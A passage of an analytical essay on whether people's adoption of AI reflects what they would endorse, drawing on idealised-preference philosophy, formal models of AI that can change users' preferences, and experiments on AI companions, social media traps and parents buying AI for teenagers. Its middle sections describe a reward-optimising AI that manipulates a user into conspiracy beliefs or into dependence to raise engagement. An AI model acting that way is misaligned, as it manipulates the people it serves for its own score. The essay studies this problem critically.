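In AI research, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the aim for a very powerful AI. The AI would start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and would act on those wishes where they agree. The procedure wouldn't have to be permanent, since people's extrapolated wishes might include replacing it.

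In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. If that hope would grow stronger as Fred matured, Yudkowsky would say that the murder isn't part of what Fred wants.

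Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if she would need a long education first, and long-distance if her present self couldn't understand it at all. He would give distant future selves more power to prevent things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

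Yudkowsky is much stricter about people extrapolating each other's wishes, because he thinks they are unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks other people should accept Fred's answer. By this rule, if a user has heard the case for the candid assistant and turned it down, a critic can't say that she really wants it. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further, but he describes the procedure it would use only as "something complicated".

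Greater knowledge might also change what a person wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who cares about a puzzle involving patterns on a grid. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the scientist knows, he might come to care about the puzzle, but that wouldn't show he had wanted to solve it all along.

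### Can one person compare every life?

To judge which life would be best for her, an ideal self has to know what each possible life would be like. Between 1988 and 1995, the philosophers David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each questioned whether anyone could know this. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, after ten years with the candid assistant, a user can't find out what it would have been like to begin with the agreeable one.

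Sobel later defended informed-desire accounts as the most plausible, while acknowledging that he hadn't answered every serious objection. This objection is weaker against claims about adoption, which usually compare a few products instead of whole lives. In discussing another objection, he describes a careful test of ice cream in which people cleanse their palates between flavours and the order varies. Users could similarly try each assistant for a month in a random order. The first assistant would still affect their view of the second, but researchers could estimate this effect by comparing the two orders.

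The order in which people learn things matters more if it permanently changes what they value. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A person who read it early might interpret everything she learned afterwards as an egoist would, but she might reject it if she read it last, even though she would end up with the same information.

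Railton saw this problem. He argued that we can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more thing, so a long series of small changes might take us to A+. But he admitted that this assumes the order of learning doesn't affect where she ends up, which he called a big "if". An experiment could settle whether order matters for a handful of facts about two assistants, though nobody can settle it for every possible fact and desire.

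### Why idealise at all?

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection. If things are good for a person only because of her attitudes, why not use the attitudes she actually has? Sobel recounts Enoch's comparison with a watch. Charging its battery makes sense only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch displays. Enoch argued that improving a person's attitudes likewise makes sense only if there is already a right answer for them to track, which these theories deny.

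Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't a desire for that thing as it is. If a user mistakes a product's flattery for honesty, informing her lets her desire respond to the actual product, without presupposing which product she ought to want. Enoch concedes that his objection has little force against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value.

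I think Sobel's reply justifies giving the ideal self more facts, including facts about what an experience is like, but gives no reason to make that self calmer, kinder or more consistent. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to pick an ideal whose wishes are so hard to know. That may be true of philosophers, but in a public argument about AI, an answer that nobody can check is useful to someone who wants to rig it.

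### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith thinks the harder problems go beyond correcting facts. He lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Only one has made a straightforward factual error, a man who wants his "puppy" to be happy when it is an unconscious robot. Others have wishes that conflict with each other or that they would rather not have. If a user wants both comfort and candour, learning everything about the two assistants may not tell her which wish should take priority. Carlsmith also asks why the ideal self should decide in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one". The user who opens the agreeable assistant at night and disapproves in the morning could likewise ask why her morning judgment should count for more.

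She might choose the procedure herself, but she may be as torn about how to decide as about the assistants. Her preferred procedure might also be a bad one, such as settling her values early and ignoring any later evidence.

Letting a person's ideal self choose the procedure for idealising her is circular, and it rules out very little, because almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. Carlsmith notes that a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. He concludes that idealised selves are at most advisers, and that the actual person has to decide which of them to trust. If he is right, there may sometimes be no fact about what a user "really" wants for a critic to discover, because she hasn't decided yet.

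### An ideal that fits any result

Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences are "theoretical constructs" that nobody can observe directly. Scientists often use such constructs successfully, so this alone isn't a defect. But claims about informed preferences can't be tested unless someone says what observation would count against them.

Suppose a critic says that people don't really want the agreeable assistant. A user studies its record and keeps using the assistant, and the critic replies that she hasn't taken the facts in. She spends a week reviewing the plans that failed and still keeps it. He says she would decide differently if she were less anxious. She comes back from a relaxing holiday and renews her subscription, so he says her need for praise comes from a harsh childhood and that a rational person would have outgrown it.

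An admirer of the assistant can likewise dismiss the choice of a user who gives it up, by saying that she has read too many alarming articles, underrates encouragement, or is ashamed of enjoying praise. Any of these explanations could be true of some users. But if the critic and the admirer may add a new condition to the ideal after every result, either of them can claim that people really want, or really don't want, any AI. To make a claim that could be proved wrong, they have to describe a perfectly informed and rational user before they see what actual users choose.

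### Looking for agreement

One way to repair the standard is to accept a judgment only when many ways of idealising a person lead to it. Carlsmith discusses this as a hope and offers no data. He expects his possible idealised selves to disagree about a lot, but he doubts that many of them would want to eat as many bricks as they can. He could therefore call eating bricks a mistake without deciding which of those selves to trust.

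In an invented example, 70 of 100 users adopt the agreeable assistant. Researchers give one random group the facts and a month's trial of both assistants, and 40% then choose the agreeable one. They give another random group the facts and a debate between satisfied users of each, and 50% choose it. The gap between adoption and endorsement is 30 points by the first procedure and 20 by the second, so by either procedure, too many people have adopted it. If a third procedure led 75% to choose it, the gap would range from −5 to 30 points, and even its direction would depend on the procedure. As with Bernheim and Rangel's frames, adding procedures can widen the range but never narrow it.

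The procedures may also agree about the group without agreeing about its members. In the example, 60% turn down the agreeable assistant after the trial and 50% do after the debate. If the groups are comparable, the share who would turn it down under both procedures is at least

60% + 50% − 100% = 10%,

and at most 50%. Putting the same people through both procedures wouldn't settle the matter, because they would come to the second already changed by the first.

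Similar procedures can also easily produce agreement. Ten versions of the same lecture will probably lead people to similar conclusions, and if every group gets its explanations from the same AI, they may all pick up its slant. Agreement would be more convincing if critics and admirers of the assistant each designed some of the procedures. Even then, looking for agreement across procedures will work best where people hardly disagree. Most procedures would turn people against an assistant that steals from them, but many may lead people to different conclusions about how to weigh candour against comfort.

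### Taking small steps

Another repair is to drop the requirement of perfection and use steps that researchers can observe. They give people one more fact, or one more hour to deliberate, and ask them to choose again. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggests idealising people in "baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith agrees that this is reasonable. The reader expects the simplest version of this method to become much less useful after a few steps, once people have dealt with the most obvious problems.

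Suppose a researcher presents people with facts in stages, and the share choosing the agreeable assistant falls from 70% to 54%, then 46%, then 42%. Each drop is half the one before, and if that pattern continued, the share would approach 38%. That isn't necessarily the share of fully informed people who would choose the assistant, because nothing guarantees that the pattern will continue. The drops may have shrunk simply because the researcher presented the most striking facts first.

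A better test would give another random group the same material in the opposite order. If that group also ends near 42%, the order probably made little difference. If it ends at 58%, there is no single answer to what people would want after learning these facts, let alone all facts.

People may also stop changing their choices because they are tired or want to look consistent. To check, researchers could add a strong new argument on each side and see whether anyone's choice changes. Railton warns that giving people information to find out what they want may change what they want. A control group would show the effect of merely taking part, but not whether the information revealed a preference or created one.

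The cases of Lonnie and Tad suggest an indirect test. Railton expects people to do better, on the whole, when they want what their ideal selves would advise them to want. If most users' ideal selves would recommend the candid assistant, then people randomly assigned to it should usually end up more satisfied with their lives than people assigned to the agreeable one. If they don't, that would be evidence against the assumption but wouldn't refute it, because Railton claims only that good advice and well-being tend to go together.

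Researchers who take these steps are still measuring informed preference and reflective endorsement, though they take them further than usual. The ideal of a perfectly informed and rational person can give them a reason to try another step, but no one can report the result of that step until someone has taken it.

### Could researchers model values instead?

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that starting from preferences is a mistake. A preference ranks one option above another without recording why. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. They argue that attempts to correct preferences rely on outside judgements about what matters, for example to decide what counts as "full information". Researchers need some idea of what people value even to choose their questions.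 To find out whether someone values integrity, they have to know to ask about cases where honesty conflicts with kindness.

They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about along with the reasons and social norms behind it. In one of their examples, an AI assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" and not just a longer life. A thick model of the woman with the business plan might record that she wants encouragement because it keeps her working on difficult projects. The model would then predict that she would reject praise that led her to waste a year on a hopeless one. A researcher could test that prediction, but couldn't get it from a ranking of the two assistants alone.

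Edelman and colleagues' claim that their approach doesn't impose any particular vision of a good life is only partly convincing. They want the models to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, and one of their guides is what "most people would recognize as legitimate values". This could count against someone with unusual concerns. They also want to distinguish real changes of values from manipulation by asking what people would endorse on reflection, so they still have to say how long people should reflect and with what information.

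The approach's proponents say it is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A useful trial would interview users about what they value, build a model of each user, and predict which of two assistants each would endorse after a month with both. Researchers could then compare those predictions with ones based on the users' past choices and with the users' own forecasts. If the models did no better than the users' own forecasts, researchers would have little reason to trust a model when it contradicts what a user says she wants.

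## What if using AI changes what people want?

Using two assistants for a month could change what a user values. Researchers who then ask which one she endorses might be measuring a preference that one of the assistants produced.

The biologists who debated Boudry raised this possibility by asking who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high. Boudry replied that if AI will "manipulate" people only in this sense, the worry is a familiar one about addiction.

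Addiction is a problem for anyone who treats popularity as a sign of what people want, because an addictive product can create some of the demand for it. Poodles appealed to a taste that already existed, since people liked fluffy animals before anyone bred a poodle. But regular cannabis users build up a tolerance to THC, so strong cannabis creates some of the demand for stronger cannabis. An AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, might likewise create some of the demand that keeps it on the market.

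All four standards assume that the product didn't create the preference used to judge it. A user who renews a subscription reveals what she prefers after months of use. Giving her the facts corrects her beliefs but may leave her new desires in place. If she reflects, she does so with the values she has by then. Her ideal self also has to be based on some version of her. Suppose 70 people in 100 adopt an AI companion, 30 would have approved of this beforehand, and 65 approve a year later. The gap between adoption and endorsement is 40 points if we use their earlier views and 5 if we use their later ones.

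### Sour grapes and future selves

The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that adjusts to what is available. If he had always disliked grapes, he would lose nothing by going without. But he dislikes them only because he can't have them, so his contentment is poor evidence that he is as well off as he would be with them. A lonely man who decides that friends are overrated and a chatbot is better company may be in the same position. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from desires that people deliberately shape, as a user might do by choosing the candid assistant to get used to criticism.

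Other changes are hard to foresee. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices, such as whether to become a parent, in which a person can't know beforehand what the new life will be like and may come to value different things by living it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people making such choices give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves.

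In a hypothetical case, Ruth gives each of two lives a score out of 10, once before she adopts an AI companion and again after a year with it.

| When Ruth gives her scores | Life without a companion | Life with a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Before adopting | 7 | 4 |
| After a year with it | 4 | 6 |

Ruth first prefers life without the companion by 3 points and later prefers life with it by 2. Suppose someone averages her two rankings, giving the later one a weight of w and the earlier one 1 − w. Life with the companion comes out ahead only if 2w > 3(1 − w), so w must be above 0.6. The table doesn't determine w, and the calculation assumes that a point means the same to Ruth in both years.

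At least four simpler rules are possible. The standard could be what a person wanted before using AI, or what they want afterwards. It could count only changes that the earlier and later selves both approve of. Or it could count the later preferences if they formed in an acceptable way.

### Should the earlier self decide?

Under this rule, Ruth shouldn't adopt the companion, however happy she would be with it. The rule prevents a product from gaining approval by changing the person who judges it, but it also gives no weight to what people learn. Someone who expects to hate therapy but is grateful for it a year later would count as having made a mistake by starting it.

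Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a standard model of an AI that learns from rewards, a fixed function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, in which the AI takes action a and the world moves from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and the scoring function becomes R_θ, so the same step can score well in one cognitive state and badly in another. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing the AI's actions) is best under R_θ for every θ the person could reach.

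Under the earlier-self rule, the AI maximises the sum of R_θ₀ over all steps, where θ₀ is the person's initial state. In one example, Charlie starts out endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that follows this rule would encourage these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

The rule doesn't even stop the AI from changing people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial ambition would push him into writing poetry. He would come to hate it, but the AI would keep him writing because he once wanted to.

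### Should the later self decide?

If we judge by Ruth's later preferences, she was right to adopt the companion. But if she had gone without it, she would presumably have continued to prefer life without it, and that choice would have been right by the same standard. Adopting anything would therefore be right as long as people got used to it. If users thanked an AI for convincing them of a conspiracy theory, their thanks would count in the AI's favour.

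In the formal version, the AI maximises the sum of R_θH, where θH is the person's final state. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now, but he would be glad of it afterwards. An AI that optimises for Bob's final preferences will convert him even if it can act only once.

They find a similar problem with scoring each step by the person's preferences at the time, which may seem fairer. The first time the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, he scores it at −100. This makes him a conspiracy theorist, so he scores each later showing at +100. Over three steps the total is 100, which is more than the AI would get by leaving him alone, so it converts him.

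Their theorem generalises this to cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and an irreversible switch from the first state to the second. Let r₁ be the best long-run average score per step if the AI never causes the switch, using the person's preferences in the first state. Let r₂ be an average the AI can achieve after the switch, using their preferences in the second. If r₂ exceeds r₁, then over a long enough period every policy with the highest total score changes how the person's preferences develop.

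Ruth's case doesn't meet this condition if the scores measure her satisfaction, because she rates her life without a companion at 7 beforehand and her life with one at only 6 afterwards. But suppose the company scores its AI by minutes of use. Ruth uses the companion for 0 minutes a day if it never wins her over and 90 if it does, so an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to win her over. A real system might not find a way to act on that incentive.

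Making the AI plan over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets a click today, but readers later stop trusting the site, so only an AI that ignores the future would choose it.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden makes a more attractive case for trusting the later self. He argues that people can regard their future preferences as their own even if they can't predict them or wouldn't like them now. Leaving a decision to one's future self is then just a form of delegation. He would judge economic institutions by whether they let each person satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on when she chooses. By that standard, Ruth should be free to adopt the companion in January and give it up in December, without anyone else having to judge which life is better.

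The economist Christian Schubert objected that people also want to develop, sometimes by restricting their own future choices. He suggested asking whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replied by imagining a choice between a well-stocked supermarket and a small shop that sells only things the shopper has never tried. He argued that most people doing their weekly shopping would care more about getting what they want than about learning to want something else, and that someone free to buy anything can buy unfamiliar things too.

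Sugden's reply is convincing about groceries but less so about AI companions. If Ruth spends evenings with her companion when she would otherwise have met people, she is still free to go out, but she is less likely to discover that she would enjoy it. Asking Schubert's question would reveal this loss, while asking Sugden's would not. Sugden accepts that some people would choose outside restraints to protect themselves from addictive products, but he thinks such cases are exceptional. He also points out that markets tend to sell both restraints and ways to escape them. If one company sold a lock to keep an assistant candid, another might soon sell a way round it.

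### Do both selves have to approve?

Carroll and colleagues propose a third rule, which compares the AI's policy with a policy of doing nothing. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total score as judged from state θ. Among the policies that pass, they look for one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one state's scores and at least as good by all the others'.

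Ruth's companion fails this test because her earlier self prefers life without it. A companion that introduced her to a local choir might pass, if she would welcome that both before and after. The test allows beneficial influence, but an influence fails if she would object to it in any state she could reach, even one she never reaches. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise the rule as trivial because doing nothing always satisfies it. This is slightly too harsh. Doing nothing always passes the first test, since it is exactly as good as itself, but it fails the second if the choir plan is better for one of Ruth's selves and no worse for the rest. They also have a reasonable practical worry, shared by Carroll and colleagues, that people's possible selves disagree about so much that the rule may often forbid an AI from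 doing anything.

The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If Ruth already has the companion and is thinking of giving it up, someone could treat her present life as the baseline. Her later ranking would then block the change, and she would keep the companion only because she already has it.

### Does it matter how the change came about?

Carroll and colleagues observe that retelling Bob's story can make the influence seem desirable without changing any of the scores. For instance, he might dread learning the piano but be glad of every lesson once he can play. If the scores are the same in both stories, they leave out whatever makes piano lessons better than conspiracy theories. This is a strong argument for looking at how a preference changed.

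It is difficult to say which ways of changing what people want are acceptable. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues told the AI grading the transcripts not to count a value judgement as distorted if Claude had helped the user articulate values she already held, or had corrected a factual mistake and her values had adjusted naturally. These cases are fairly easy. The instructions also exempted "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption" of values, which leaves the grader to decide what is inappropriate.

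Kanwal and Tran try to make the limits more precise. They model the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences as changing together, in response to both the AI's actions and the design of the interface. The AI should try to improve her well-being within five constraints:

- Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much over time.
- At the end of the period, she should approve of what happened.
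- The AI should change her preferences only within set limits.
- Factual errors that affect her preferences shouldn't be expected to grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint relies on the later self's approval, so a companion that wins people over could satisfy it easily. The third is supposed to prevent this. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under a baseline policy. Δ(t) must never exceed a cap δ, and its sum over the whole period must not exceed a budget B.

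Suppose Ruth would want to spend two hours a week with a companion under the baseline. With the AI, she wants three hours in the first week, five in the second and eight in the third, so the distances are 1, 3 and 6. If the budget B is 12 and the cap δ is 5, the total of 10 is within the budget, but the third week exceeds the cap. If she instead wants six hours from the first week on, the distances are 4, 4 and 4, which satisfy both limits. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far her preferences are from the baseline, which is why it allows a sudden jump to six hours but not a gradual rise to eight.

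The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor, since a good tutor also changes what students care about. They acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline works badly for someone already addicted, because helping her quit would count as a large influence. They leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance open and say that choosing them involves value judgements, so the fourth rule also depends on the judge's values.

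Economists have long known that, under certain conditions, a competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates this theorem with extra conditions. One is that nobody can unilaterally manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. If a company that sells AI companions breaks this condition, supply may still match demand and the product may be cheap, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the outcome is efficient, though it could be.

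Perrier suggests a corrective charge based on how much the manipulation affects the user's welfare. To set such a charge for Ruth's companion, a regulator would have to know whether the companion had harmed her. It had according to one of her two rankings, but not according to the other.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that the more power an AI has over people's preferences, the less their purchases and engagement reveal about their welfare. Ruan therefore proposes stricter requirements for AIs with more of this power, including disclosure, reversibility, users' endorsement on reflection and independent measures of well-being. The principle is sensible, but Ruan deliberately offers no equations and doesn't specify how much extra evidence a given level of influence requires.

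### Learned taste or dependence?

Some of that evidence now exists. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with AI that tries to form relationships with its users.

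They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All measures except health use 100-point scales.

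| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was in the first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

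The novelty of the warm versions wore off, while people gradually came to like the cold ones more. Yet sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people may be a little sad at the end of any routine. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, which isn't what one would expect of a deepening friendship.

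On average, then, this looks more like mild dependence than a learned taste, but individuals varied a lot. About 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more, which fits a learned taste, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would end up in the second group. That is only about 4 percentage points, so most people in that group would probably have been there even with the relationship-avoiding version.

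The results also suggest that a developer who relies on ratings from first conversations will overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant a month later. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. This could be because developers selected models that made good first impressions, or because of developers' own ideas about what a good assistant is like.

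A trial of this kind would be more informative about someone like Ruth if researchers also asked why her score for life *without* the companion fell from 7 to 4. She may have come to value solitude less, or her friends may have stopped calling because she was always busy. In the second case, her values may not have changed, but her alternatives have become worse. Developers who will no longer work without AI could likewise have discovered a better way to work or lost some of their old skills. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking Ruth to score life without a companion but with the friendships she had a year ago, and by testing developers' unaided work before and after they start using AI.

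Researchers could also test whether the preference survives a break. Elster thought that preferences people learn from experience tend to last when circumstances change back, whereas adaptive ones tend to reverse. Suppose people use an AI companion for three months, go without it for three, and then choose whether to have it back. If 60 in 100 want to keep it before the break and 55 still want it afterwards, daily use alone probably isn't sustaining the demand. If only 20 do, habit probably accounts for much of the demand. Habit also seems to explain much of the earlier app use of the phone users who were still using their apps less weeks after researchers stopped paying them to cut back.

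The break could itself cause sour grapes, since people who can't have the companion may persuade themselves that they never needed it. Telling participants at the start that they can have it back would reduce this risk.

A preference that survives a break may still rest on a false belief. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a relationship-seeking version raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points out of 100. If Ruth wants her companion back because she thinks it has missed her, researchers should explain what the program does between conversations and ask her again.

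## Can people each choose an AI that they would rather nobody used?

Ruth's friends may have stopped calling because they have AI companions too. If so, giving up hers wouldn't bring them back. She might keep it and still wish none of them had ever started. She wouldn't be contradicting herself, because she can prefer to keep her companion while her friends have theirs, and also prefer a situation in which nobody has one.

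Suppose students in a class compete for grades, and each decides whether to let AI write her essays. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one student, counting her grade, her effort and what she learns.

| | Nobody else uses AI | Everyone else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She uses AI | 12 | 8 |
| She abstains | 10 | 5 |

If the other students abstain from AI, a student scores 12 by using it and 10 by abstaining. If the others use it, she scores 8 by using it and 5 by abstaining. She does better by using AI in both cases. The same is true of every student, so they all use it and get 8 each, although they would have got 10 each if they had all abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though everyone knows the scores and chooses without error, and AI hasn't changed what anyone wants.

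The gap between adoption and endorsement therefore depends on what we ask the students. If we ask whether they would each keep using AI while the others do, they all say yes and the gap is zero. If we ask whether they would rather everyone used it or nobody did, they all choose nobody and the gap is 100 points.

Early users may not notice a problem. Suppose that when a share X of the other students use AI, a student who uses it gets a payoff of 12 − 4X and one who abstains gets 10 − 5X. Everyone gets 10 when nobody uses AI, and users get more than that until half the class has joined. After that they get less, but the advantage of using AI over abstaining is 2 + X, so it keeps growing as more students join.

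### Paying to get rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern in social media. Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a product when a share X of others use it, u(0, X) what she gets from abstaining, and p the price. They distinguish two measures of what the product is worth to a user:

value given others' use = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

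value compared with a world without it = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0).

She is in a trap if the first is positive and the second is negative. If AI is free, the first is 8 − 5 = 3 for the students and the second is 8 − 10 = −2. Surveys that ask people how much they would accept to give up chatbots for a month measure only the first.

In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues measured both among American college students, who made choices that could affect their accounts and their pay. The table gives the average value that users put on four weeks of access.

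| What users were valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account, if other students kept theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Their own account, if researchers had offered the other participating students money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Having the app on campus at all, for themselves and the other participants | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that, on average, users would have paid to shut down everyone's accounts, including their own. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether people would pay to get rid of any app. The average value of having map apps on campus was clearly positive.

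The size of these effects among students in general is uncertain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The campus-wide shutdown would also go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students, and Instagram participants estimated the chance of this at about 45%. But those who thought the shutdown more likely put an even lower value on having the app around.

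This kind of trap gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their products. If an AI company reduced the lone abstainer's score from 5 to 3, the advantage of using AI would rise from 3 to 5 with no improvement in the product. Selection could then favour AI that leaves abstainers worse off.

### What parents buy and what they would ban

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) studies whether AI for schoolwork creates a similar trap. In the main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers bid for a $60, three-month subscription to Claude Pro for their child. The researchers carried out the bids of one parent in 100. As in *PRISM-X*, the rules made it best for parents to bid what the subscription was worth to them.

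Each parent made four bids, one each for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in her state used AI. The average bid rose by $1.83 for every 10-point increase in that percentage. It was therefore about $11 higher at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%.

All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. A random half also read a warning based on the Turkish school trial, in which students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it. The warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on students' thinking skills by about 0.44 standard deviations. It lowered the average bid by only 36 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from $2.55 lower to $1.83 higher). Yet 57% of the parents who read it said they would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44%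 of the others.

Across both groups, 458 of the 993 parents said they would prefer this and also let their own teenager use AI at least occasionally. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a "rat race" to explain how both could make sense. Suppose a subscription costs $10 and a parent thinks it will do $20 of long-term harm to her child's skills. She will buy it if the short-term gain is worth at least $30 to her. If the gain is worth $40, she buys it, even if $25 of that is the benefit of not falling behind classmates who use AI. But she also supports a ban, because if nobody used AI she would lose only the other $15 of benefit and would avoid both the $10 fee and the $20 of harm.

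This explains why a worried parent would still buy AI, but not why the warning left the average bid almost unchanged. If the students in the class learned that AI harmed each user by one more point, they would still use it, but its advantage over abstaining would fall from 3 to 2. In the formal model, another effect could offset this fall. If AI also weakens other children's skills, a child's own skills may become less valuable, so losing some of them matters less. A simpler explanation is that parents may have thought a paid plan would do little extra harm, because about 95% of their teenagers already used AI.

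The result also depends on what else parents read. In a second experiment, none of the 999 parents read about the benefits for writing, and the warning reduced the average bid by about $4. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger warning, which cited a wider body of research, also reduced demand. In both cases, parents who read the warning still bid more when more teenagers used AI, so the warning didn't remove the pressure to keep up.

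### Pressure or a recommendation?

Parents might bid more when AI is popular because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. Economists call this social learning. If social learning explained the results, parents who thought more teenagers used AI should have rated it more highly and been less keen to ban it.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. They asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban differed by only 2 percentage points between the groups. They then told 674 parents that, in a sample from their state, either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers used it. Both figures came from real samples the researchers had collected. Parents who saw the higher figure raised their estimates of how many teenagers used AI by 15 percentage points relative to the others. But they rated Claude Pro only 0.18 points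 higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was only 3 percentage points lower, and chance could explain either difference.

Social learning is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though it could play a small part. The evidence against social learning is indirect, because neither experiment measured what parents would pay. When the researchers asked parents why they allowed AI while wanting to ban it, about 20% gave answers that the researchers classed as social pressure, the most common category. But that category included, for example, the view that AI is now so widespread that a teenager should know how to use it. Another 11% said they couldn't or didn't control what their child did.

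The parents may not be typical either. They came from an online research platform, and only 49.9% passed a question about how the bidding worked. The researchers excluded the rest. Parents who made four bids side by side may also have felt they ought to vary them. The 2026 paper reports a smaller experiment that checked for this by showing each parent only one case. The average bid was $17.98 when 20% of teenagers used AI and $26.02 when 80% did, a somewhat smaller but still substantial effect.

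The evidence that parents want a ban is weaker than the evidence about their bids, because saying yes to a ban had no consequences for them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of TikTok users made choices implying that they would be better off without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%, so hypothetical answers don't err consistently in one direction. A better test for AI would have parents bid for a rule covering their child's whole class, and would put some of the results into effect.

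### When AI gets worse as more people use it

Besides fear of falling behind, a trap can come from AI's work getting worse as more people rely on it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a model of this.

In the model, people work in random pairs and split the benefit equally. Each can do her part herself, leave it to AI or do nothing. Human work produces a benefit of b and takes c_h in effort. Using AI takes less effort, c_a, and produces b − mx, where x is the share of people who use it and m is how quickly its quality falls as x rises. The model includes this decline because developers train new AI on text and images that older AI produced, which can make its output less accurate and less varied. People gradually copy whoever is doing better, and welfare is the average payoff.

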